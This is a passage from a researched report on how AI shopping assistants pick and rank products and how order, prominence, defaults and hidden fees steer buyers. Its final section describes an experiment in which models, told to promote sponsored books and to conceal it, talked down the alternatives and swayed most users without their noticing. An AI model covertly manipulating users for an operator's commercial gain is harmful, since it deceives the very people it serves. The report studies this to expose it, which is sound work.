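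In March 2026, OpenAI let merchants go back to using their own checkouts (*Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*, 2026). By 5 December 2026, its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* listed the factors for ordering merchants as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller, with no mention of checkout. The order still affects what people pay, because ChatGPT usually shows the first listed merchant's price first, and that price may not be the lowest.

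OpenAI lists separate factors for choosing the products themselves. ChatGPT considers the request and its context, such as saved memories, along with product data from merchants and other providers, and OpenAI's safety and product policies. It also considers the answer the model generated before it received any new search results. This is a documented way for brands the model learned about in training to get into the product results.

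Between 31 October and 5 December, OpenAI removed two assurances from this help page: that ChatGPT selected products independently, and that the results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". It kept the statement that product results are not ads. Companies edit help pages for many reasons, so the edit is not evidence that partnerships now affect the results.

Checkout could become a factor again because ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced in November, works only on websites that don't block AI agents. An agent that has to complete a purchase therefore has a practical reason to prefer shops where it can pay. Whether OpenAI will use this in its ranking is conjecture.

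### Merchant feeds

Feeds are the best-documented route, and since July 2026 they may also be the most important. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* sets out one file format for search, ads and checkout. A product in the file is eligible for search unless the merchant opts out, but ChatGPT might not show it. Shopify shops are connected automatically. Most other merchants have to apply, and in September there was a waiting list, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*.

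That article reported an analysis by Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. Profound labelled each product ChatGPT recommended by whether it came from a web search or a feed. The share from feeds rose from 8.26 to 61.54 percent on 10 July, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and was about 65 percent by early September.

Profound also compared the merchants referenced on 7–9 July with those on 10–12 July. The ten most prominent merchants' share of references rose from 22.5 to 41.8 percent, and the number of different merchants fell from 13,524 to 10,607. Of 687 Profound customers, 450 lost at least a third of their visibility in ChatGPT's shopping results, while 67 gained at least a third. Shoppers' needs can't have changed that much in three days, so this is good evidence that a new source of candidates can change which shops an assistant recommends.

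The figures come from prompts that Profound's customers chose to track, not from real shopping sessions, and Profound's labels depend on its reading of network logs. OpenAI has not confirmed the shift or linked it to GPT-5.6. Profound also reports that a statistical model explains 83 percent of the variation in visibility among customers with large swings. But the model predicts each customer's visibility from changes in web and feed retrieval, the two sources that make up that visibility, so a good fit was almost guaranteed.

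Profound, which sells visibility tracking, advises brands to connect a feed and warns that a brand without one is ineligible for 65 percent of recommendations. That overstates the risk, because a shop that stocks the brand may include it in its own feed.

OpenAI had an ordinary reason to use more feeds, since a merchant's own file should have more accurate prices and stock levels than an old copy of a web page. It may also have had a commercial reason, because a merchant that has prepared a feed for search has already done part of the work needed to advertise. Profound describes the shift as a strategic decision that covers both shopping and ads, but its only evidence is the timing. Feeds clearly affect which products ChatGPT considers, but it is conjecture that OpenAI favours them for ad revenue.

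### Licensed content and the cost of searching

OpenAI has licensing deals with some publishers, but the evidence so far suggests that its search index does not favour their pages in how it presents them. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, reported RESONEO's finding that extracts from licensed and unlicensed sites had the same format and length and were equally fresh. This finding covers only pages that a search has already found. Licensed pages could still be more likely to be found in the first place, but that is conjecture.

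The cost of fetching a source may matter more. OpenAI can search its own index without paying an outside supplier, but it gets Google's results through companies that copy them. RESONEO found that quick answers to product questions on the free plan drew about 98 percent of their extracts from OpenAI's index. When it asked the same questions in thinking mode on a paid plan, 99 percent came from Google. Two people who ask for headphones in the same words can therefore get candidates from almost entirely different sources, depending on their plan and mode.

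Outside measurements document this split, but the motive is uncertain, partly because searching one's own index is also faster. According to Peec AI's *ChatGPT built its own search index*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave another reason for building the index when he testified in Google's antitrust trial. He said OpenAI had "significant quality issues" with search data from suppliers other than Google, and that Google had refused to work with OpenAI.

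### AI search compared with Google

Chen and colleagues gave Google and four AI systems 1,000 requests for rankings, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". They compared the websites each AI system cited with those in Google's top ten results. They measured overlap by dividing the number of websites on both lists by the number of different websites across the two lists. Two lists of ten websites that share two would score 2/18, or 11 percent.

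| System | Overlap with Google's top ten |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 15.2% |

Even Google's own Gemini shared few sources with Google search. In a separate set of 300 questions about consumer electronics, 34 percent of Google's results were social media or forums, compared with 8 percent of GPT-4o's sources and 1 percent of Claude's. The AI systems relied more on independent media and reviews, but when the user wanted to buy something, 52 to 68 percent of their sources were companies' own websites. A buyer who asked one of these systems would have seen more material from sellers and less from other customers.

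These models are now old, and ChatGPT's sources have changed since. In RESONEO's data, about a third of the pages ChatGPT took from one of its outside suppliers were on Google's first page for the same queries. The results from OpenAI's own index overlap much less with those of established search engines. Search Engine Land reports that only 1.5 percent of the addresses the index returned were in Bing's top 20.

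Recommended products may overlap with search results more than cited websites do. WrittenlyHub's *50M Shopping Queries Hit ChatGPT Daily and Most Brands Don’t Show Up* cites a March 2026 study of 43,000 products, in which 83 percent of ChatGPT's recommendations were among Google Shopping's top 40 unpaid listings. WrittenlyHub is a marketing site, and Khan, a marketing blogger, attributes the figure to Peec AI and Search Engine Land. The figure doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because they counted cited websites and compared them with only ten results.

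If the 83 percent figure is right, any commercial weighting in Google's shopping results may have carried over to ChatGPT without anyone at OpenAI choosing it. The move to feeds in July has probably reduced ChatGPT's dependence on Google, but RESONEO found that it still relied on Google for the best prices, reviews and some product details.

Google also earns money from shopping, so its results are not a neutral baseline, and a low overlap with them is not itself a sign of steering.

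### When AI filters and the customer chooses

Most shoppers still make the final choice themselves. El Housni and Ibn Brahim (2026), in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets*, model this as two stages. A retailer offers a catalogue S, the AI shows the customer a shortlist C of at most K products, and the customer buys one of them or nothing. The chance that the customer buys product i from the shortlist is

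P(i | C) = vᵢ / (1 + Σ vⱼ)

where v is how attractive each product is to the customer, the sum covers everything in C, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. A product outside C has no chance, however high its v.

Suppose, for example, that a user finds A twice as attractive as each of the other three pairs of headphones, so A has a v of 2 and the others have a v of 1. From a shortlist of A, B and C, the user has a 2/5, or 40 percent, chance of buying A and a 20 percent chance of buying B. If the shortlist is B, C and D, each has a 25 percent chance. B gains sales even though the user likes it no better. The user chooses freely and sensibly at this stage, but someone who studied only the purchases might think A was unpopular.

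In El Housni and Ibn Brahim's model, the AI ranks products by its own set of weights, w, which need not match the customer's. A product's chance of first place is its w divided by the total for the catalogue. The remaining products then compete for second place in the same way, and so on until the shortlist is full. The retailer's expected revenue from one type of customer is

Σ_C Q(C | S) · R(C)

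where Q is the chance that the AI shows shortlist C, and R is the average revenue from a customer who sees it. Like Qiu and Mei's equation, this adds up what happens over every set that might survive the filter.

To estimate the AI's weights, the researchers collected 32,400 rankings from small OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Each prompt listed ten real chargers, robot vacuums or pet leashes and described a customer who cared most about price, value or quality. The model ranked its top five. The fitted weights correctly predicted the AI's first choice 78.8 percent of the time on sets of products held back for testing.

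The researchers then simulated customers and calculated which catalogue would earn a retailer the most. A retailer that ignored the AI's filter lost between 2.52 and 11.37 percent of its potential revenue on average, depending on the size limits for the catalogue and shortlist. In the worst single case it lost 57 percent. Losses were usually larger when the shortlist was shorter. Average losses also ranged from 5.75 to 24.06 percent when the AI's ranking was unrelated to what customers wanted, but only from 0.59 to 5.74 percent when it matched closely.

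Retailers that took the filter into account generally did best with a smaller catalogue, sometimes one so small that the AI had to show everything in it. This suggests that commercial incentives can also shape the candidate set through the catalogue, since a retailer can gain by withholding a product that the AI would shortlist ahead of a more profitable one. The AI in this model has no commercial motive, and neither the assistant's operator nor the user would know what was missing. But the customers were simulated, and the study measured retailers' revenue, not whether customers got products that suited them.

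### Whether conversion and availability measure what users want

An operator could object that the score includes a conversion term for the user's benefit. People mostly buy things they want, so headphones that sell well may have qualities that text matching would miss, such as a shape that fits most heads. An availability term is even easier to defend, since nobody benefits from a recommendation for an out-of-stock product.

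This is a good reason to use such data, but it doesn't justify every weight. Suppose the operator finds that a weight of 0.5 best predicts whether buyers are still satisfied after a month. With that weight, A, B and C remain, as they do on relevance alone. If the operator then raises the weight to 2 because sales go up, the loss of A is steering, even though a smaller conversion term would have served users. If a weight of 2 had best predicted satisfaction, dropping A would help the average buyer, and the commercial interest would have changed nothing.

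Past sales also depend on what earlier users saw. An assistant that never shows A collects no new evidence about how well A sells, so if the original prediction of 2 percent was too low, it may stay that way.

OpenAI defended Instant Checkout in a similar way, writing that it considered whether a shop offered the feature "to optimize the user experience". Buying in the chat saves a few steps, but Walmart's customers, as noted earlier, were much more likely to complete a purchase on its own website. At least at that retailer, a preference for shops with Instant Checkout would not have matched what shoppers preferred.

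## Why people overweight what is shown first or most prominently

People who use search engines and online shops click on an item far more often when it is at the top of a list than when it is lower down, so the order of a shortlist can affect sales even if its contents are fair. The position effect is the part of an option's chance of being chosen that depends only on where it appears. El Housni and Ibn Brahim's model of shopping doesn't include this effect, because customers in the model weigh up everything on the shortlist, wherever it appears.

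On one search engine, the first result drew 32.5 percent of about 300 million clicks and the second drew 17.6 percent, according to *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), testimony to the US Senate. These figures don't isolate the effect of order, because search engines try to put the best result first, and it would get the most clicks even if users ignored the order. To measure that effect, researchers have to rearrange the results without telling users.

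### Secretly reordered search results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005). In the first phase, which produced usable recordings of 29 students, the students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the first much more.

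In the second phase, software secretly rearranged Google's results. One group of students saw the normal order, a second saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected any manipulation. Only 16 recordings were usable, which left five or six students in each group.

Separate judges rated how relevant each result's summary looked. In the swapped group, when the judges preferred the first result, students clicked on it alone 15 times and on the second alone once. When the judges preferred the second, students clicked on the first alone 10 times and on the second alone 7 times. If position had no effect, the preferred result should have drawn a similar share of these clicks in both cases. Students did respond to relevance, but the top position offset most of the difference in relevance between the results.

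Reversing the order of the results had a more visible effect. The average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and students clicked less often. They reacted to the worse results but did not guess what had caused them.

Joachims and his co-authors conclude that the students trusted Google's order, and call this "trust bias". But in the first phase, about 43 percent of the clicks on the top result came before the student had looked at the second one, as far as the eye tracker could tell. In those cases, the student had stopped looking after the first result, rather than comparing the two and deferring to Google.

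*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) also reports that students favoured higher links even when the summaries were less relevant. All five of the earlier paper's authors also worked on this one, and the design is the same, so it is not independent confirmation.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in 2016. Google's top result received up to 80 percent of first clicks in its usual place, about 55 percent when shown second and about 50 percent at the bottom of the page. Position predicted what students looked at better than relevance did, but relevance was a much better predictor of their clicks. Many students were taking courses related to library science, so they may have been unusually careful searchers. They also rated the results' relevance themselves after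 finishing each task, when they already knew which result had answered the question, and this could make relevance look more important than it was.

Position affected attention in all of these studies, though their samples were small. Their results differ on how often people find a better result despite its bad position. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found that people often missed it. When the result they needed was low on the first page, people searched for longer and were less likely to find it.

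### Hotels in random order

Much better evidence comes from the travel site Expedia, which showed some of its customers hotels in random order for eight months in 2012 and 2013. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) uses these data to study separately which hotels people click on to learn more and which of those they book. The details below come from an earlier version, Ursu's 2016 dissertation, which covers 166,036 searches, about 31 percent of them with hotels in random order.

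When hotels were listed in random order, those in the top five positions were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than those in position 21 or below. Hotels in positions 6 to 10 had an advantage of 2.7 points. The hotels at the top were no better on average, so these differences are due to position.

However, a hotel's position made no detectable difference to whether people booked it after clicking. About 7 percent of clicks in the random lists led to a booking. The rate was only 0.01 percentage points higher for the top five hotels than for hotels in position 21 or below, with a standard error of 0.28 points. Hotels at the top sold more rooms because more people opened their pages.

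Under Expedia's normal ranking, by contrast, hotels placed higher got more clicks and also more bookings per click. The random lists suggest that the extra bookings per click came from the quality of the hotels Expedia put first. Without the random lists, position would appear to affect both whether people click and whether they then book.

In the published version, Ursu estimates that moving a hotel down one place has the same effect as adding $1.92 to the cost of inspecting it. One earlier study without random lists had put the cost of a lower position as high as $35. Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and a disproportionate number of them ended in a booking. The data therefore leave out people who saw a random list and gave up without clicking, and position may have mattered most to them.

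### Search order and opinions

Order might also change what people think of the options. In a 2015 paper reprinted in the Senate testimony, Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this using a mock search engine with 30 real search results about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. American participants, who knew little about either candidate, could search for up to 15 minutes. Everyone had access to the same pages, but one group saw those that favoured Julia Gillard first, another saw those that favoured Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

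After three experiments with 102 people each in San Diego, the researchers ran a larger one online with 2,100 people. To make the bias harder to notice, they moved one result for the other candidate up to third place. Of the 1,400 people in the two biased groups, 701 preferred the candidate their results favoured before searching, and 961 did afterwards.

The paper reports a 37.1 percent rise in support, from 701 people to 961. As a share of everyone in those groups, support rose from 50 to 69 percent. That increase of almost 19 percentage points is about half the relative figure, but it is still large for a few minutes of searching. The effect was about half as strong among people who said they were familiar with the candidates.

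A final experiment studied undecided voters in India during the 2014 election. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* puts the effect at about 12 percent and warns against applying it to a whole electorate, since many voters don't use search engines to learn about candidates. The effect was smaller in this real campaign, probably because people had heard about the candidates from many other sources.

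Several later experiments found the effect again. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports a shift of 39.0 percent. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) tested topics other than elections with 1,137 people and reports shifts of 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 percent. The 25.0 percent shift, on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, amounts to 31 more people out of 246. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports a smaller shift, 11.5 percent, after a single search. In a separate group that searched three times, the shift grew from 14.3 to 22.6 percent.

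In all these experiments, the first page of results mostly took one side, so it might have persuaded people who read only that page, whatever order the results were in. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues tried to remove this complication by giving 364 people a single page of ten results, always five on each side, on a question such as whether zoos should exist. The order was nearly balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased, and the extreme order put all five results for one side at the top. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page.

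Attitudes moved by about the same amount in all three conditions, and the researchers conclude that order probably doesn't change attitudes by itself. But their main test measured how far each person's attitude moved, regardless of direction, so it was poor at detecting a push towards one side. When they looked at direction, they found a difference in the extreme condition. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the supporting results first became 0.50 points more supportive, while people who saw the opposing results first became 0.17 points less supportive. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

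The difference seems to come from what people read. In the extreme condition, supporting pages made up 74 percent of the pages people opened when the supporting pages came first and 32 percent when they came last. Among the 77 participants who opened equal numbers of pages from each side, the order had no detectable effect. As in the Expedia result, position affected which pages people opened, but there was little sign that it changed how they judged a page after reading it.

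### When price or quality stands out

Position is only one way to draw attention. A large price or a bold claim about battery life can also affect a choice by making one attribute of a product more noticeable than the others. Economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer set out a theory of this in *Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013). They assume that an attribute stands out when it differs from the average of the options under comparison, and they measure the difference in proportion to the size of the numbers:

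salience = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

Here a is the product's own price or quality, and ā is the average across the options. The buyer values a product at its quality minus its price, but gives less weight to whichever attribute stands out less. The theory multiplies that attribute by δ, a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the buyer weighs both attributes fully.

Their example is a choice between two wines. A French wine has a quality of 30 and an Australian one 20, in units worth a dollar each to the buyer. The French wine costs $20 in a shop and $60 in a restaurant, and the Australian one costs $10 and $50. The French wine is worth $10 more and costs $10 more in both places, so a buyer who gave quality and price full weight would be indifferent. The table shows what happens if δ is 0.7.

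| Place | Wine | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | French | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.7 × 30 − 20 = 1 |
| Shop | Australian | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4 |
| Restaurant | French | 0.09 | 0.04 | 30 − 0.7 × 60 = −12 |
| Restaurant | Australian | 0.11 | 0.05 | 20 − 0.7 × 50 = −15 |

In the shop, the price stands out because one wine costs twice as much as the other, and the buyer takes the cheaper one. In the restaurant, the same $10 is a small part of the bill. Quality stands out instead, and the buyer orders the French wine. (The restaurant values are negative because the prices are so high. The example assumes that the diner will order one of the two.)

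The theory also implies that a seller can change which wine a buyer chooses by adding one that nobody buys. Suppose the shop adds a third bottle that is no better than the French one but costs $30. The average price is now $20, the same as the price of the French wine, so the French wine's price no longer stands out but its quality still does. Its value to the buyer rises from 1 to 30 − 0.7 × 20 = 16, while the Australian wine's value stays at 4. Adding an expensive pair of headphones to an assistant's candidate set could change the choice in the same way, even if retrieval happened to add it by chance and the other pairs and their descriptions stayed the same.

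The theory is simple and gives clear predictions once the set of options being compared is fixed. But a buyer might also compare the wine with last week's prices or with a beer, and a researcher who chooses the comparison afterwards can explain almost any purchase. The formula also deals only with contrasts between numbers, so it gives no extra weight to an option for coming first or having a photograph.

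### Taxes and fees that appear late

Field experiments show that people underweight costs that are hard to see. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, worked with a Californian supermarket that, like most American shops, left sales tax off its price tags and added it at the till. For three weeks, they added tags to about 750 products, such as cosmetics and deodorants, showing the price with the 7.375 percent tax included. Sales of those products fell by about 8 percent compared with other products in the shop and with the same products in similar shops.

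The total prices hadn't changed, and a survey found that most shoppers already knew which goods were taxed. They just didn't use this knowledge until the tax was in front of them. The unfamiliar tags might have put some people off for other reasons, and the study covered one shop for three weeks. But the researchers found a similar pattern in beer sales across the United States, where taxes included in the shelf price reduced drinking much more than taxes added at the till.

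*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at the ticket marketplace StubHub. In 2015 the company randomly divided millions of users into two groups. One group saw prices with all fees included from the start, and the other saw the fees only at checkout. The second group spent about 21 percent more and was about 14 percent more likely to complete a purchase. They also bought better seats, which usually cost more. The timing of the fees affected experienced users too, although they had good reason to expect a fee.

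StubHub then moved the fees to the checkout page for everyone. It had good reason to expect this to raise revenue, and nobody had to favour a particular seller or event. A company could gain in the same way if its assistant showed headphone prices without delivery costs, and that version would win an A/B test on revenue.

### Defaults

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. An assistant creates one when it puts a single pair of headphones in the basket and asks the user to confirm. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if half of people choose an option when they have to ask for it, roughly three quarters end up with it when it is the default.

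That average is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maximilian Maier, František Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimated average effect from 0.43 to 0.04 standard deviations. The corrected evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults.

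Defaults can still work, but the individual studies differ so much that the average of 0.68 is a poor forecast of the effect of preselecting a product in an assistant. The StubHub result is a better guide to commercial effects because it comes from one very large experiment with real purchases.

### Bias, saved effort or a fair inference

People who follow the order of a list may be making a mistake, but they may instead be saving effort, because each further option takes time to read about. They may also infer that whoever made the list put the best options first.

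People may favour top results because they infer that a higher rank means a better option, and that inference is often correct. Under Expedia's normal ranking, higher-ranked hotels earned more bookings per click, so rank did carry information. The Cornell students who clicked on a top result with a less relevant summary may also have had good reason to trust its rank. The judges compared summaries, while Google's ranking may also have reflected the pages behind them. Epstein also describes an experiment that weakened people's trust in rank by first having them look up simple facts, with the right answers in random positions on the list. Biased political results then influenced them less, as one would expect if people learn from experience that the top result is usually right.

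People also favour earlier results because reaching later ones takes more effort. In the analysis of 300 million clicks, the last result on the first page drew 140 percent more clicks than the first result on the second page. The two results should be about equally relevant, but reaching the second page takes an extra click.

Ursu used a feature of Expedia's site to test whether hotels higher on the list get more clicks because they take less effort to reach or because customers assume they are better. Expedia usually reserved a few places on the list for advertisements that offered an unnamed hotel at a discount. When an advertisement took fifth place, the fifth-ranked hotel appeared sixth. Its rank had not changed, so customers had no reason to think less of it, but they had to look slightly further down the list to find it. In the randomly ordered lists, its chance of a click fell by about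 2 percentage points. Ursu concludes that position affects clicks through the effort of searching, not through expectations about quality.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis covered a single destination. Some customers may have clicked on the advertisement instead, but the data don't record those clicks. Others may judge a hotel by how far down the page it is, without considering which entries are advertisements. The test is good evidence that effort plays a part, but it doesn't rule out inference.

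Plain bias is the hardest of the three explanations to establish for rankings, because someone who seems to follow the order blindly may be trusting it or saving time. The evidence is clearer for hidden costs. Shoppers who knew about the sales tax could infer nothing from its absence on the price tag, and adding about 7 percent to the price of a deodorant takes little effort, so their mistake came from inattention.

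Epstein and colleagues tested alerts that told people the ranking was biased. According to Draws and colleagues, the alerts reduced the ranking's effect and led people to examine more results. This suggests that some people had been relying on the order and were willing to look further once they had reason to distrust it. Epstein and Robertson had suggested that awareness of bias makes people more vulnerable, because the people who noticed it in their large experiment shifted by 45.0 percent, compared with 36.3 percent for the rest. But only 120 people noticed, so the first figure is very uncertain, and those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

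A more decisive experiment would show shoppers a list in random order and tell half of them that it was random. In that half, the position effect should disappear if people follow rank because they think it signals quality, but remain if they do so to save effort. The experiment could also require some shoppers to read about every option before choosing, so that following rank would no longer save them effort. If those who also knew the order was random still favored the top options, that preference would be hard to justify.

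### When the order serves the operator

Relying on an assistant's ranking can be sensible and still leave users open to steering. Suppose a user has read about the first pair of headphones on the list and would pay $3 to avoid the effort of reading about the second. Suppose also that when the list is ranked by how well the headphones suit the user, the second pair has a 20 percent chance of being worth $10 more to them and is otherwise no better. Reading about it is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 on average, which is less than $3, so the user is right to stop.

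The operator then starts ordering the list by expected commission, and the chance that the second pair is better rises to 50 percent. Reading about it is now worth $5, but a user who still trusts the order will stop after the first pair, as before. This user now misses out on $5 of value on average instead of $2, and so is $3 worse off than under the old order. A user who knew about the change would put in $3 of effort to read about the second pair, always find the better one, and end up only $1 worse off.

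Telling users how a list is ordered can correct a mistaken inference about the order, but they still have to make the effort to check the options. Users may also be slow to notice a change in the order on their own, because they rarely learn what they would have thought of an option they skipped. In Schultheiß and colleagues' experiment, students spent 37.6 seconds on a results page in completely reversed order, compared with 23.4 seconds when only the top two results were swapped and 16.5 seconds on a normal page. An operator that moved profitable products up by a place or two would give users much less reason to look further than one that reordered the whole list.

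Raw clicks can mislead an operator's ranking system in the same way as past sales, because whatever the system already puts first will look popular. Joachims and colleagues proposed a partial solution, counting a click only as a sign that the user preferred that result to the higher-ranked results they had skipped. Preferences inferred this way agreed with human judges about 81 percent of the time, while the judges agreed with one another about 90 percent of the time. The method works because a user who skips the top result has chosen against the displayed order, so it gets no information from a user who clicks only the first result.

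An order that earns the operator more is not necessarily worse for users. Compiani (2023) finds that a platform maximising immediate revenue should favour high-margin products, which conflicts with what is best for customers. But the same analysis, applied to Expedia data, produced an order that was better than Expedia's own for both customers and revenue. Ursu's dissertation reaches a similar result with an order based on what customers would value most. Both results were calculated from models, not tested on real customers. If they are right, Expedia could have earned more by serving its customers better. Once a company has made all the changes to the order that benefit both, it can raise revenue further through the order only by making customers worse off.

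## How an assistant's screen gives some options more weight

The experiments on search results and hotels used long lists, where people had to make some effort to reach the lower options. An AI assistant usually shows only a few products, so first place may matter less. But it also adds advice, pictures and buttons, each of which can make one product more prominent than another.

### Six ways to make a product stand out

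An assistant can name a single pick, as ChatGPT did when it called a CeraVe cream "Best overall". The pick works much like a default, because accepting it takes no further effort. Users may also infer that the assistant has compared the alternatives for them.

Assistants often show products in a carousel, a row of cards that the user swipes through. Users may favor the first card, as they do the first search result, because they trust the ranking and are reluctant to keep looking.

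A product with a photograph is easier to spot than one that appears only in the text, and a price in large type encourages users to compare prices instead of other features, such as battery life. The prices of neighbouring products also affect what people choose. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) recounts that the retailer Williams-Sonoma sold more of its existing bread maker after it introduced a larger, more expensive one, although the old model's price and quality hadn't changed.

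When only some items have a buy button, those items appeal to people who want to finish quickly. Amazon's Shop Direct includes more than 100 million products from outside merchants, but according to Guo and colleagues, Amazon's software can complete the purchase for only tens of millions of them. A user might settle for one of those to avoid filling in a form on another site. Walmart's experience with ChatGPT's checkout shows that a buy button doesn't always have this effect.

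An ad just below the answer reaches users when they have finished reading and are deciding what to do next. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this position by inserting the same short ad before, early in, late in or after the same answer. People compared the versions in pairs, and their choices were used to score each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 would mean no preference. When the ad was labeled "Sponsored", the position after the answer scored highest both for overall preference (0.364) and for which ad people would click if they had to choose one (0.369). An ad before the answer was easy to notice but unpopular. The study measured stated intentions rather than real clicks, and its ad was text attached to the answer, whereas ChatGPT shows ads in a separate box.

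Suggested next questions save people the effort of thinking of their own, and they draw attention to whatever they mention. If an assistant ends an answer about headphones by asking how much noise cancelling the user wants, the user may give noise cancelling more weight when choosing a pair. None of the experiments below tested this.

### First place and persuasion in a shopping chat

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether prominence affects choices in chat. The researchers ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, and preregistered both by filing their predictions and methods in advance. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and expected to receive it. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them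 as sponsored, so about 20 percent of people would choose a sponsored book if promotion had no effect.

The first experiment, in January 2026, had three groups:

- The search group used an ordinary search page with ten results, of which the top two were sponsored. Nothing on the page revealed this.
- The carousel group chatted with an assistant that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. The system prompt told the model to ignore sponsorship and not to add descriptions to the cards.
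- The persuasion group saw the same carousel, but the prompt told the model to push people towards the sponsored book and to write something about each book.

The second experiment, in February, kept the instruction to persuade. One group was warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw "Sponsored" labels on those books. For the other group, the model's prompt included instructions to hide what it was doing.

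Each person who chatted used one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results did not differ significantly between models.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Carousel, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
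| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Instructing the model to persuade had by far the largest effect, raising the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with the carousel alone. This is strong evidence of what a model can do when an operator tells it to sell, but not of uninstructed steering.

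The carousel group is the closest to uninstructed steering, because the sponsored book came first but the model had no instruction to promote it. People in this group chose the sponsored book only 4.4 percentage points more often than people in the search group, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the search page also put sponsored books first, so this comparison measures the effect of moving from search to chat. Chance is a better baseline for measuring the effect of first place. The carousel group chose the sponsored book 6.8 points more often than the 20 percent expected by chance, which was a significant difference. First place therefore seems to have had a modest effect, though a one-third increase in sales would matter to a seller.

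The effect may have been modest because five cards are easy to look through, so people had less reason to stop early than with Ursu's long lists of hotels. Regular readers also have their own tastes, and a title and author tell them a lot about a book.

Another likely reason is that the persuasion worked through words, which the model in the carousel group could not add to the cards. In the persuasion group, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They also tended to add caveats to the other books or describe them flatly, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did more of this. Praise for the sponsored book did not predict the choice, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book received it. These are correlations, since the models decided what to write in each conversation, but they suggest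 that playing down the other books may matter more than praising the sponsored one.

### What the carousel test could have missed

The neglect of alternatives could also arise without an instruction. Suppose a merchant's feed gives the model a full description of one pair of headphones, while a web search gives it only 200 characters about another. The model will probably write more about the first pair, so users may choose it more often. This is conjecture, and the carousel group could not have revealed such an effect because its cards showed only the books' original descriptions.

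For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about a single named pick. It also didn't test what happens when only some products have a picture or a buy button. Its result for first place applies to a row of similar cards shown without advice.

Salvi and colleagues planned groups large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the carousel and search groups runs from −3.9 to 12.7 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and quite a large one.

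Choosing the sponsored books at random made the comparison fair, but a commercial ranking system would promote products that people are likely to accept. First place might help those products more than it helps randomly chosen ones. The researchers similarly note that advertisers could match their products to each user.

The experiment also covered a single session and cheap goods. Over months, users might come to trust an assistant more or learn to discount its advice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an assistant covertly argued for one side of a policy question, with little effect. But people may hold political views more firmly than a preference between two novels, so repeated persuasion could still work in shopping.

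### Whether people notice the promotion

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Hardly anyone identified the sponsored books when they were promoted only by the order of the results. About one person in nine in the search and carousel groups reported a bias, and most of the books they named were not sponsored. In the persuasion group, 22.3 percent reported a bias, and 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. Most people in that group did not notice that the model was promoting books to them. When the model hid that it was promoting books, even fewer people noticed, but it also persuaded fewer of them.

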